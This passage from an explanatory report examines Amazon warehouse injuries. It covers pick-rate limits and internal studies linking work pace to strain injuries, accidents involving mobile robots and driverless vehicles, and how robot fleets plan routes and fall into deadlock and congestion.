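The larger figure equals the share of picks that the limit would have removed (458 ÷ 2,398 = 19.1%). Risk would fall by the same share only if it were proportional to picks. Each additional 100 picks would then add 4% or 5% to the risk, rather than less than 1%.

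A footnote in the Committee's report adds to the suspicion that someone mixed up the two. It quotes the Amazon document as putting average picks above the recommended range "by 19.1% to 41.8%," but the average was about 24% above the upper end of the range and 42% above the lower end. The 19.1% comes from dividing the excess by the average instead of by the limit, which gives the proportion of picks above 1,940. The same number appears once as an excess over the limit and once as a reduction in risk, and the arithmetic fits neither description.

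The figures would agree if "0.7% to 0.9%" meant percentage points and the average risk were between 17% and 22%. In that case, 458 fewer picks would lower the risk by three or four points, which is a 19.1% cut. An average risk that high would be more than twice the rate of recordable injuries at Amazon's warehouses in 2021, but a count that included minor injuries could reach it. Without the team's calculations, 3% to 4% is the better supported figure, because it comes from an explicit estimate of how risk changes with picks.

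The limit of 1,940 picks is based on a threshold for total compression of the lower back, and the Committee does not know how Amazon chose that threshold. The limit is an estimate of when the load becomes excessive, so injuries do not necessarily rise sharply once a worker exceeds it.

If the lower figure is right, the number of picks explains only a small part of the difference in injuries between robotic and traditional centers. Suppose workers at a traditional center pick half as many items, about 1,200 a shift. Doubling that to 2,398 would raise the risk by 8% to 11%, far less than the 77% increase in non-severe injuries that Burtch and colleagues found. The rest would have to come from something else, such as less walking, pressure to meet targets, or differences between the buildings. But the Elderwand estimate may not hold over so wide a range, because it came from robotic warehouses,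 where nearly everyone already works quickly and without walking.

### Why Amazon dropped the limit

The Elderwand team proposed enforcing the limit with Mind & Body Moments, an existing Amazon program that shows workers an hourly message suggesting 30 seconds of stretching or breathing exercises. Under the proposal, the program would also track each picker's rate. If she was on course to pass 1,940 picks, her screen would stop assigning work and display a message to take a break.

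At 13.5 seconds per item, a picker reaches the limit of 1,940 items in about seven hours and 17 minutes, which would have left an hour and 43 minutes of working time for breaks. The existing pauses total less than five minutes a shift, so it is unsurprising that Amazon's own document reported no reduction in recordable strain injuries from them. Amazon would have needed about 24% more picking hours to ship the same number of orders under the limit.

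The team warned that launching the tool at 25 sites at once could have "a huge operational impact". It recommended a small "pre-pilot" to check for disruption, though it acknowledged the sample would be too small to measure any effect on strain injuries.

Amazon never enforced the limit. Its lawyers first told the Committee that the software's suggested breaks had been ineffective in the pre-pilot. They later cited testimony that the tool sampled people's work in a way that could not enforce an upper limit. In its public reply, Amazon says only that the pilot showed the intervention to be ineffective. But testing a tool that fails to limit picks can't show whether fewer picks would prevent injuries. Amazon could also have lowered the pick targets without the tool.

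### What happened when Amazon stopped punishing slow work

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining warehouse workers for being slow. Its injury rate then fell to 40% below the 2019 level, and for a few weeks it was lower than the latest available national average. The company set up Project Soteria to find out why.

The Soteria team analyzed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 possible influences on injuries, including staffing, customer demand, the weight people lifted and their history of injury. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the factors most strongly correlated with injuries included demand at the site, the number of items each person processed per hour and the total weight they lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slow work. The team suggested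 that stress and fear of losing the job caused the increase, and concluded that the pause in discipline had contributed to the fall in injuries.

At the time of the pause, Amazon had also stopped monitoring work rates and had given workers unlimited unpaid time off until May. The team estimated that each additional 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. Someone with a sore back could stay home before it got worse, but she could also stay home without reporting it, which would lower the reported injury rate without making the work safer.

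The team recommended giving workers more flexible time off and extending the pause in discipline while it continued its research. Amazon's leaders rejected both ideas and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without lowering productivity. In October 2020 they resumed disciplining workers for speed, but only the slowest 3% instead of the slowest 5%, as the team had suggested. By 2024 the threshold was 5% again.

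The team also looked for the highest pick rate that Amazon could ask of workers at robotic sites without increasing injuries. It calculated 341 units per hour, 21% above the rate of 282 at the time. The plan for reaching that rate required Amazon to fill every position and increase unpaid time off more than sixfold. It also called for far more disciplinary write-ups, which the same analysis had linked to injuries. This is a reason to doubt that the model had separated causes from correlations. Amazon's ergonomists did not take part in the project.

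Over a nine-hour working day, both rates come out well above the Elderwand limit. The last column applies Elderwand's estimate of 0.7% to 0.9% more risk per 100 items:

| Pick rate | Per hour | Per shift | Above the limit | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderwand limit | 216 | 1,940 | – | – |
| Average in 2021 | 266 | 2,398 | 24% | 3–4% |
| Soteria, rate in 2020 | 282 | 2,538 | 31% | 4–5% |
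| Soteria, "optimized" rate | 341 | 3,069 | 58% | 8–10% |
| Target reported by three pickers | 350 | 3,150 | 62% | 8–11% |
| Highest target reported | 450 | 4,050 | 109% | 15–19% |

Soteria's most direct test of the mechanism was a trial of job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state between April and June 2021. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different task, and their musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Their average pick rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The drop in disorders was much larger than Elderwand's slope predicts for a 25% cut in picking, which suggests that variety matters as well as the number of picks. But few injuries occur at one building in three months, so the true benefit may be smaller.

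The Committee found no evidence that Amazon made the trial permanent. Amazon says some of its facilities rotate jobs, but several workers complained that they rotated only among the positions with the most strain injuries. One of them reported a year after her interview that managers had begun to enforce rotation strictly.

### Do slower workers get hurt more?

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed slowing down the robots by having the fleet software leave a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before the next pod reached a picker, a change Amazon calls "pod gapping". If a picker took three to five items from each pod, that gap would lower the average picking rate to about the Elderwand limit.

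Amazon's head of workplace safety asked another internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's work. Core AI's economists and scientists reached the opposite conclusion. In their data, people who averaged 250 units an hour were injured at just over half the rate of those who averaged 100. They suggested that slower workers tended to have more "frailty", meaning a greater intrinsic likelihood of injury. They recommended against the pod gapping trial, and Amazon did not go ahead with it.

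Core AI's result could be correct without showing that a faster pace is safe. Suppose Ana picks 250 items an hour and has a 4% chance of being injured in a year, while Ben picks 150 and has a 6% chance because of an old back problem. Working faster might raise both risks by a tenth, but comparing the two would still show that the faster picker had the lower risk. Setting a target requires knowing how Ben's risk changes when he has to speed up, which comparing him with Ana doesn't show.

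Core AI acknowledged part of this problem. It compared people's rates with injuries on the same day and could not follow individuals over time, so some of the slow workers may have slowed down because they were already hurt. One man told the Committee that he picked 212 items an hour before a shoulder injury and only 55 an hour months later. The team also had no data on target rates, and noted that people with high targets might rush and injure themselves more often per item.

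Amazon calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and says its economists found the project flawed. Austin Nichols, an economist on the Core AI team, testified that Soteria had failed to control for other influences and that he did not accept its claim about the pause in discipline. The criticism about controls is fair, because so much changed at once in spring 2020, the period Soteria studied. But Core AI's study had a similar weakness, and it examined only the pod gapping proposal, not Soteria's earlier recommendations on discipline and time off. Amazon had rejected those about two years before, citing concerns about productivity.

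Amazon also argues that speed doesn't cause injuries, because its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries got faster. But Amazon says it sped up deliveries by storing goods closer to customers and removing steps, so we can infer little from delivery speed about how many items a picker handles in an hour. The company's stronger point is that a Washington state judge heard weeks of evidence and ruled that regulators had not shown its pace of work to be hazardous.

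A fourth internal analysis, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team, covered January 2017 to April 2022 and found "a strong correlation between injury and productivity metrics" at robotic fulfillment centers for small goods, but weak or no correlation at several other kinds of building. This fits the idea that speed does more harm where people stand still and repeat one movement. An Amazon witness objected that the analysis had not adjusted for factors such as how long people had worked there, and new workers could well be both slower and more prone to injury.

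The pod gapping trial could have settled much of this. Amazon could have chosen stations at random, delayed the pods at half of them for a few months, and compared injuries between the two halves. The same mix of people would have worked at both speeds, so frailty could not have explained a difference.

After dropping the trial, Amazon tested holding safety meetings for recent hires every two weeks instead of every four. The meetings included short videos on topics such as stretching and healthy eating. Amazon concluded that the change reduced strain injuries among those workers. The Committee considers the meetings inadequate because they leave the pace of work unchanged. Amazon's result may still be right, since teaching new workers how to move could help at any pace.

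### Injuries around Prime Day and Cyber Monday

Amazon's busiest weeks are also its worst for injuries. The Strategic Organizing Center counted serious injuries, meaning lost-time and light-duty cases, in each week of 2024:

| Sales event | Serious injuries that week | Earlier week for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Day, July | 1,032 | 770 the week before |
| Prime Big Deal Days, October | 792 | 655 the week before |
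| Cyber Monday, December | 1,043 | about 690 in late October |

An average week had about 706. The Center found similar peaks in 2023, so Amazon can predict them.

These figures are counts, and more people work longer hours during a sale. If hours rose by a third in Prime Day week, the injury rate would hardly have changed. Employers report their hours to OSHA only once a year, so nobody can calculate weekly rates from the public data. But Amazon's internal reports contain weekly rates, and Senate staff who reviewed them found that rates were by far the highest in peak weeks. So additional hours can't explain the whole increase.

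Long hours could explain some of the increase in the injury rate, because a tired worker may be more likely to get hurt in each hour she works. The Senate HELP Committee's July 2024 interim report cited 2005 research that linked overtime and long schedules to injuries. Amazon was also short of staff at some peaks, filling only 71% of its hiring needs for Prime Day in 2021. Understaffing leaves more work for each person, and the people Amazon hires are new to the job.

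The weekly counts combine buildings with and without robots, so they can't show how much robots add to these peaks. Better evidence comes from Burtch and colleagues, who found that sprains and strains rose more at robotic centers during sales.

### Who sets the pace?

The fleet software limits how fast a picker can work, because she can't take an item from a pod that hasn't arrived. It can lower that limit by spacing out the pods, as Soteria proposed. But it can't force her to work at the limit, since the pod waits if she stops to stretch.

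Workers risk being penalized for stopping because they have a target to meet. In March 2020, Amazon stopped monitoring work rates and then paused write-ups for slow work, while the robots kept bringing pods to the stations. The Soteria team reported that idle time rose, and suspected that workers were using it to break up long periods of fast work. Other pandemic rules may have added to the idle time, but this suggests that the robots alone did not determine the pace.

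Committee staff saw station screens that counted the seconds since the worker's last scan and restarted with each item. One worker said that Amazon expected him to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time spent in the restroom or waiting for a broken machine. Many stations offer games in which workers advance by working faster. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not intended to speed people up, but an internal tool used by its managers listed them as increasing productivity by 20%.

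Another program, ADAPT, compares each person's output with the target. Globeistan's *Ruthless quotas at Amazon are permanently maiming employees* describes a California worker who had to scan an item every 11 seconds and knew she would be written up if she fell behind. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes how the system uses scanner data to automatically identify workers for dismissal, against targets that keep changing. Amazon issued more than 13,000 disciplinary notices at one warehouse on Staten Island, New York, in the year to April 2020, Claims Journal reported.

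Amazon says that it has no fixed quotas and bases its expectations on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. This keeps targets within reach of most people, but it can also push the targets up. If the slowest five pickers in a hundred speed up to avoid a write-up, five others become the slowest. The team's average rises, and the next target can rise with it. In October 2020, one safeguard against this was that automatic write-ups went only to people who worked at less than half the expected rate. The Committee could not establish whether Amazon still applied this rule.

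Local managers have limited control. A spreadsheet that a worker gave to the Committee, apparently used at more than 60 sites, compares each building's performance with goals drawn largely from Amazon's central systems. Managers can press people to meet those goals or overlook a slow day, but the software carries out the decisions of the company's leaders, who determine whether slow work leads to discipline and who rejected the proposal to space out the pods.

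### Software that moves people every few minutes

The number of people at the stations matters too. If 20 pickers share the work of 25, each must handle a quarter more items or orders will fall behind. Managers used to decide how many people to put where, and Amazon has been moving that decision into software since at least 2019.

That spring, its executives told managers at BFI4, a warehouse in Washington state, to rely on a program called AutoFlow, which updated its staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it but were mostly told not to. BloombergQuint reported that the program at first overreacted to small changes in demand, sending people to new stations and then back a couple of hours later, but improved with time.

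In June 2026, Business Insider reported on Amazon's internal plans for a newer, faster system called Full Facility Load Balancing. It recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Amazon is testing it in robotic warehouses, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The plans projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year, but Amazon calls those numbers inaccurate and hypothetical, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Even if they were right, the hours saved would be only about 0.5% of those Amazon's US warehouse and logistics staff worked in 2024.

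Business Insider reported in July 2026 that many managers resisted the software's recommendations by ignoring them, finding loopholes to add staff hours and asking engineers to switch off the controls. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) summarizes their view that the software misjudged urgency and took people away from areas that needed them. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that Amazon responded by tracking overrides more closely. One planning document listed enforcing the recommendations as the final goal for 2026.

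Amazon told Business Insider that the article's central premise was wrong. It said it was testing the system at a small number of US warehouses, that managers still made the final decisions, and that some of the quoted remarks came from an early planning document. Its other recent staffing and planning tools also give advice. The company's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presents Project Eluna as an AI system that helps warehouse operators make better-informed decisions.

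The managers who kept extra people in their areas to protect output also left some slack, because each person had less to do when orders slowed down. Software that moves surplus workers elsewhere within minutes removes those quiet periods, much as the robots removed the walk between shelves. But frequent moves could work like the job rotation that Soteria tested, depending on where the software sends people. A desk job would rest a picker's sore shoulder, while stowing would have the picker reaching into the same pods.

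## How often do the robots themselves hit, crush or expose workers to danger?

Public records contain few cases of mobile robots killing or badly injuring people. Studies covering all US industries found seven deaths in 26 years and 23 severe accidents in eight years. These are minimum figures because researchers have to search the records for robots by keyword, and the data on deaths ended before the largest fleets existed. In the best-documented death, the machine worked as designed, but the worker was outside the area its sensors covered.

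### Deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the most detailed count of deaths. Layne, who worked at the federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, used the government's census of fatal work injuries. The census has no code for robots, so he searched its short descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones.

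At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the task for 17 of the 24, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A worker might expect to finish such jobs in a minute, without shutting the machine down.

The total depends heavily on what counts as a robot. NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today, about 50% more than Layne found and over a shorter period. Layne thinks his search missed some cases, partly because it didn't include the term "autonomous mobile robot" and because the census removes brand names from its descriptions.

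*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) analyzed nonfatal injuries in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. It found 77 robot accidents, 23 of which involved mobile robots and mainly caused broken legs and feet. The reports cover only the worst injuries, so they leave out minor ones such as a bruised ankle.

Workers' compensation claims include milder injuries. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (2026), Suresh, Konda and colleagues searched the records of Ohio's state insurer with a longer list of keywords. Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 possible matches, and the team kept 1,076.

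| Study | Records | Years | Cases | Stationary | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US work deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | OSHA severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 |

In the remaining 75 Ohio claims, the reviewers couldn't tell which type of robot was involved.

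Few of these cases seem to come from warehouses, but nobody has an exact number. Only four of the Ohio claims came from transportation, warehousing and utilities combined. Layne doesn't count warehouses separately, but 32 of the 41 deaths he found were in manufacturing, so at most nine could have been in warehouses. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

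These figures understate the risk in warehouses for two reasons. Industry codes describe the employer's business rather than the accident's location, so a death in a factory's warehouse counts as a manufacturing death. Very large employers also tend to insure themselves, which keeps their claims out of the Ohio data, so the total could omit many robot injuries at a company the size of Amazon.

### Accidents with driverless vehicles

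The most detailed accident records involve automated guided vehicles, which are driverless trucks and forklifts that usually follow set routes. In December 2015, one killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator in the warehouse of a water bottling plant. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) gives a preliminary but clear account of how it happened.

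The forklift stopped and sounded an alarm whenever its sensors detected an obstacle. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and triggered the alarm. If a worker pressed the emergency stop before removing the plastic, the forklift stayed still until someone reset it by hand. Otherwise, it resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone. Investigators believe that the man reached under the raised forks to remove a strip without pressing the emergency stop, and that he was bending or kneeling outside the sensors' field. When he pulled the plastic away, the forks came down on him.

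Nothing in this account suggests a malfunction. The forklift was designed to restart when its sensor field was clear, and the field was clear even though a man was under the forks. The manual required workers to press the emergency stop, and a sign on the vehicle warned them to stay out from under the forks. Both measures relied on workers following the rule every time, even though the alarm went off often. Claims Journal reported that investigators recommended training and spot checks, and that the plant bought long-handled tools for cutting the plastic. Requiring someone to press a button to restart the forklift after every stop would also have protected a worker who forgot the rule, but each stray piece of plastic would then have caused a longer delay.

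The cause of a later accident is less clear. On June 12, 2021, a worker was servicing a guided vehicle when a second one struck him with its forks and broke his leg, according to an OSHA record summarized in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. The summary doesn't name the employer. But RecallCheck, a website that republishes OSHA data, lists a severe injury report with the same date and the same kind of accident in *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*. That report, which almost certainly describes the same event, places the accident at a plastics plant in Grandview, Missouri, and adds that the first vehicle had stalled.

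The stall was a failure, but it didn't hurt anyone by itself. Neither record shows why the second vehicle kept coming. Its sensors may have failed, or they may not have covered the space in front of the forks. It may also have been following its normal route because nobody had marked in the control software that a person was working there. The remedy would be a repair in the first case, another sensor in the second, and a way to close part of the floor to traffic in the third.

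The same plant had other accidents, according to separate RecallCheck reports. In August 2020, a worker broke both legs between a forklift and an automated forklift, and in December 2022 another worker broke a leg in an accident involving a guided vehicle. Three injuries at one address in under two and a half years suggest a problem with the site, perhaps its layout or the way people and vehicles shared the aisles.

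In some accidents a person was partly in control. RecallCheck shows that at a Menard site in Wisconsin in 2019, a worker was steering a guided vehicle by hand when it swung around and hit another one, pinning and breaking the worker's leg. A more serious accident happened in December 2020, when a warehouse truck hit a storage rack while changing from manual to automated operation. The truck was moving at only 5 miles an hour, but the 231-foot rack collapsed and much of its 1.5 million pounds of stock came down, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's most interesting cases*. The collapse crushed and killed a worker 200 feet away. A sensor that detects people near the truck could not have prevented this death.

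### Which machine released the bear repellent?

On December 5, 2018, a can of bear repellent burst at Amazon's fulfillment center in Robbinsville, New Jersey. The spray contained capsaicin, the irritant in chili peppers, and workers reported burning eyes, burning throats and trouble breathing. Ambulances took 24 people to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and medics treated about 30 more at the site, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Most of the 24 soon went home.

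Accounts of the cause changed. On the day of the incident, Fortune reported that the can had fallen off a shelf. The township then announced that "an automated machine accidentally punctured" it, as quoted in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018). That headline called the machine a robot. Amazon declined to explain how the can was damaged, Fox Business reported in *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn’t its first*.

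Amazon gave a different account the next year. According to Gizmodo's *After Bear Repellent Incident, Amazon Plans to Store Some Hazardous Products*, the company said the can had come out of its packaging and may have burst when it pressed against safety fencing. Plausibly, a robot was carrying a pod with the can sticking out, and the can caught on the fence around the robot floor. But Amazon didn't identify a machine, and OSHA, which opened an investigation, doesn't appear to have published its findings.

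Automated equipment was probably involved, but the evidence doesn't show that a robot pierced the can. The catalog entry that includes AI Incident Database's *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical* (2018) is titled "Warehouse robot ruptures can of bear spray and injures workers", which is too definite.

If Amazon's later account is right, the incident could have happened without any robot malfunctioning. The fleet software would have moved the pod as usual, with no information that a can had come loose or that its contents were dangerous. Amazon's response focused more on the goods than the robots. It added manual checks when products arrive or go onto shelves, adjusted its hazard-detection technology, and planned separate warehouses for the riskiest items.

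The release affected about 54 people, more than twice the number of severe mobile-robot accidents that Sanders and her colleagues found in eight years. But most of those people would not count in a study of severe injuries, because they went home after treatment.

### Fences, vests, scanners and locks

Rick Faulk, chief executive of Locus Robotics, which competes with Amazon's robot business, told Supply Chain Dive that the shelves on Amazon's fenced robot floors can weigh over 1,000 pounds and that anyone who walked onto one of those floors would "end up in a hospital". He has an interest in making the system sound dangerous, and he conceded that Amazon has several fail-safes against collisions. However, trained staff work inside the fences, so the fences can't protect them.

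Amazon's main safeguard for those staff is a vest that signals the wearer's presence to the robots, so that nearby robots slow down and the fleet software sends others around the area. Before the vest, workers had to use the software to mark the area they were entering, a step they could forget. The vest makes that step unnecessary, but it protects only people who wear it.

Other robots detect people directly. A laser scanner measures the distance to objects around the robot, which slows down when something enters an outer zone and stops when something enters an inner one. The inner zone has to be at least as long as the distance the robot needs to stop:

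stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 meters per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows by 1.5 meters per second each second when it brakes. It would travel 0.45 meters before braking and 0.75 meters while braking, or 1.2 meters in all. A person walking toward it at 1.6 meters per second would cover another 2.1 meters in that time, so the zone would have to be about 3.3 meters long. Doubling the robot's speed would quadruple its braking distance. A longer zone is safer, but in a busy aisle the robot would keep stopping for people who would not have crossed its path.

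Scanners also have blind spots. Many scan a single flat plane near the floor, so they can miss a raised arm, a person leaning in from above or a load that sticks out. RecallCheck has a report of a 2021 accident at a UPS site in Texas, where a pole carried by a guided vehicle struck a worker in the chest. The report has no information on the vehicle's sensors, but a scanner near the floor could easily miss someone standing beside the end of a long pole. Sanders and her colleagues recommend systems that can detect individual limbs.

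The standard protection during repairs is lockout, in which the worker cuts the machine's power and puts a lock on the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. Layne recommends a complete shutdown and lockout for non-routine work on traditional industrial robots. Those steps would probably have prevented the death at the bottling plant. But in a fleet, locking out one machine leaves the others running. The worker in the 2021 accident could have locked out the stalled vehicle and still have been hit by the second one. Protecting him would also have required closing the surrounding area to traffic.

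### Robots on the open floor

Amazon's Proteus robots have no fence around them. Few people come near a moving robot on a fenced floor, though a mistake when they do can be serious. Without fences, people may pass robots hundreds of times a shift, so even a very small chance of injury at each encounter can add up. Sensors and software have to prevent the collisions that a fence would have prevented, and protect visitors and new hires as well as trained technicians.

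Robot companies disagree about whether enclosing robots is safer than running them without barriers. In Supply Chain Dive, an executive at Fabric, which sells enclosed systems, argued that separating robots from people makes an accident extremely unlikely. Faulk argued that robots like his, which use laser scanners to detect people, don't need barriers. Each was describing his own product, and public data can't show which design is safer.

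The main US standard for mobile robots is ANSI/A3 R15.08. Its first part, from 2020, sets safety requirements for the robot itself. Its second part, from 2023, covers the system and how a site uses it, which matters because a robot that is safe in a wide aisle may be dangerous at a blind corner. A separate US standard, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, covers driverless industrial vehicles such as guided forklifts. MHL News cited the 2012 edition of that standard after a worker at a Kraft warehouse in Illinois died between a guided vehicle and a metal rack. The international standard for driverless trucks is ISO 3691-4, revised in 2023. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies to industrial robots such as fixed arms.

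These documents come from industry and standards bodies and are not in themselves federal regulations. OSHA's *Robotics* page refers employers to a chapter on industrial robots in the agency's technical manual, last issued in 2021.

Some evidence suggests that standards help. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards contributed. But they had no reliable count of the workers exposed to robots, so part of the decline could reflect fewer people working near them. The decline is also weak evidence about R15.08, whose first part came out only in the final year of the data, and about mobile robots, which accounted for 6% of the claims.

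### How does this compare with strain injuries?

Strain injuries are far more common than severe accidents with mobile robots. Amazon says strains generally make up more than half of its recordable injuries. If that was true in 2024, there were over 19,500 that year. The 23 severe accidents with mobile robots average about three a year, but comparing the two numbers is unfair because a strained shoulder rarely requires a hospital stay.

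The Ohio claims allow a fairer, though very rough, comparison. They include about three mobile-robot injuries a year, most types of robot claim being minor. Ohio has around 4% of US jobs, and its state insurer covers about two-thirds of the state's workers, so the same rate nationwide would give:

3.2 ÷ (0.04 × 0.67) ≈ 120 injuries a year

Fleets have grown since 2020, and the largest employers are mostly missing from the data. But even if the true number of mobile robot injuries nationwide were ten times the number in the data, Amazon alone would still have about 16 times as many strain injuries.

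About a fifth of the robot-related claims in Ohio involved overexertion and similar bodily strain, such as a back injury from loading parts for a robot. These claims cost $10,121 on average, compared with $5,503 for injuries from contact with objects and equipment. But direct contact can kill a healthy person in seconds. A safety manager who looked only at the number of injuries would spend almost the whole safety budget on strain and might keep using a forklift that restarts by itself.

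### Why nobody can calculate a rate per robot-hour

The number of injuries robots cause per hour of operation would show whether they are becoming safer as fleets grow, but public data provides neither the injury total nor the hours. The count of injuries depends on the words people use on OSHA's forms, and employers don't have to report how many robots a site has or how long they run. Even a full list of robots wouldn't be enough, because the same number of injuries would produce a rate ten times higher if each robot ran for two hours a day than if each ran for 20.

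Injuries per robot-hour would also be a misleading measure of danger. Suppose one warehouse has 1,000 robots behind a fence and another has 50 on an open floor. Every robot runs for the same number of hours, and each warehouse has one robot injury a year. Per robot-hour, the fenced warehouse looks 20 times safer. But if technicians spend 2,000 hours a year inside the fence, while workers in the other warehouse spend 40,000 hours a year near moving robots, an hour near the robots is 20 times more dangerous in the fenced warehouse.

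The more useful denominator is the time people spend within reach of a moving robot. A company could estimate this from vest signals, gate records and robot sensors, and could use the same sources to count near misses. Employers don't have to send OSHA any of this information.

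## What happens when robots in a fleet get in each other's way?

Robots that get in each other's way usually stop and wait. Routing software is built to prevent collisions, so crowding usually causes delays instead. On a very crowded floor, the delays can spread until hardly any robots move. The public rarely hears of a collision unless it leads to something worse. In July 2021, three robots collided at a London warehouse of the online grocer Ocado and started a fire that took more than 13 hours to control. Ocado had lost a whole warehouse in 2019 after an electrical fault set one robot on fire.

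### Planning routes that don't clash

Researchers call the routing problem multi-agent path finding. The software divides the floor into cells and time into steps, and in each step a robot either moves to a neighboring cell or waits. The software must find each robot a path to its goal that doesn't conflict with any other robot's path. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), which sets out standard definitions for the field, lists several kinds of conflict. The two basic ones are a vertex conflict, in which two robots occupy the same cell at the same time, and a swapping conflict, in which two neighboring robots trade cells in a single step and would have to drive through each other.

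*Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of the field, has an example with two robots on a grid of two rows and three columns. Robot 1 starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right. Robot 2 starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right. If the software plans each route separately, it may produce this:

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top left | Bottom left |
| 1 | Top middle | Bottom middle |
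| 2 | Top right | Bottom right |
| 3 | Bottom right | Top right |

Each route is as short as possible, but in the last step the robots swap cells. Conflict-based search, a common method, looks for such clashes, forbids one robot or the other from making the move, and plans again. Here it could move Robot 1 down one column earlier, so that it follows Robot 2 along the bottom row. Both robots would still arrive in three steps.

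That solution works only if a robot may enter a cell at the moment another leaves it. Ocado's system uses a stricter rule. According to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, each robot gets clearance for a square on the grid, and no other robot may enter until the first has reported that it is moving away. A larger safety margin adds time to every trip. If Robot 1 had to leave a full step between itself and Robot 2, for example, it would arrive one step late.

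Warehouse planning never ends because each robot gets a new task as soon as it finishes the last. Researchers measure success by throughput, the number of tasks the fleet completes per step. Finding the fastest set of routes is impractical for large fleets, so planners use good ones instead. Even that takes a lot of computing. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that the company's fleet already uses all the available computation time to improve its plans.

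### How a valid plan ends in a deadlock

Suppose four robots fill a two-by-two block of cells, and each has to move one cell clockwise. If they all move at once, no two robots share a cell and no two swap places, so the plan is valid under the two basic rules. But if each robot must wait until the cell ahead is empty, none can start. This is a deadlock, in which every robot is waiting for another in the group and will stay stuck unless something changes the plan.

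Delays can cause a deadlock too. For example, suppose Robot A is due to leave an aisle one cell wide at step 5, and Robot B is due to enter through the same end at step 6. A's wheels slip and it falls three steps behind. B finds the first cell free, enters on schedule and meets A head-on. Both stop, and one has to back out, but neither can if other robots have already queued behind each of them. This can happen even when the routes were planned correctly and every robot obeys the rule against collisions.

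Congestion is the milder form, in which robots still move but spend much of their time waiting. A waiting robot occupies a cell that others may need, so a queue outside one busy station can extend into a crossing aisle and delay robots going somewhere else. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) describes the same feedback in simulation, where congestion got worse as more robots stood still. A run ended and counted as a failure once more than half the fleet was stationary.

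Engineers can prevent deadlocks outright, for example by letting only one vehicle into an aisle at a time. They can also let more vehicles in and check whether each move risks a deadlock, or let deadlocks form and then order a robot to back up. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reviews simulations of guided vehicles in which outright prevention sharply reduced throughput once there were more than about five to seven vehicles. Checking each move worked better with long aisles and more vehicles, but no approach was best in every layout.

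### When more robots deliver less

A larger fleet has more robots to do the work, but each one meets more traffic. Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, worked out how these effects combine for robots with no central planner. Each robot in their model heads for its goal with some random wobble and stops when another robot is close in front of it. As long as jams stay small, the number of goals the team reaches per second is roughly:

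goals per second = number of robots ÷ (travel time + encounters per trip × time lost per encounter)

Adding robots raises the numerator of this fraction, but also the number of encounters. Without wobble, the robots lock into clusters and almost nothing arrives. Wobble lets them turn out of a jam, but it lengthens every trip by a factor of about *e*^(σ²/2), where σ is the typical size of the wobble in radians. A σ of 0.5 adds 13% to the distance, and a σ of 1 adds 65%. Larger teams need more wobble to avoid jams, so there is a best team size, beyond which another robot slows the others by more than it contributes. Small wheeled robots in the researchers' laboratory behaved much as the model predicted.

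Warehouse fleets have central software, which can delay the decline but not prevent it. Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, tested a new routing method in a simulated warehouse with 1,091 free cells. The table compares the method's throughput, with a small, fixed amount of computing and with much more, to that of Online GGO, an existing method that keeps adjusting the penalty on each route to reflect recent traffic. The third column is the number of robots divided by the throughput.

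| Robots | Free cells occupied | Steps per task for each robot | Tasks per step | Tasks per step, more computing | Tasks per step, Online GGO |
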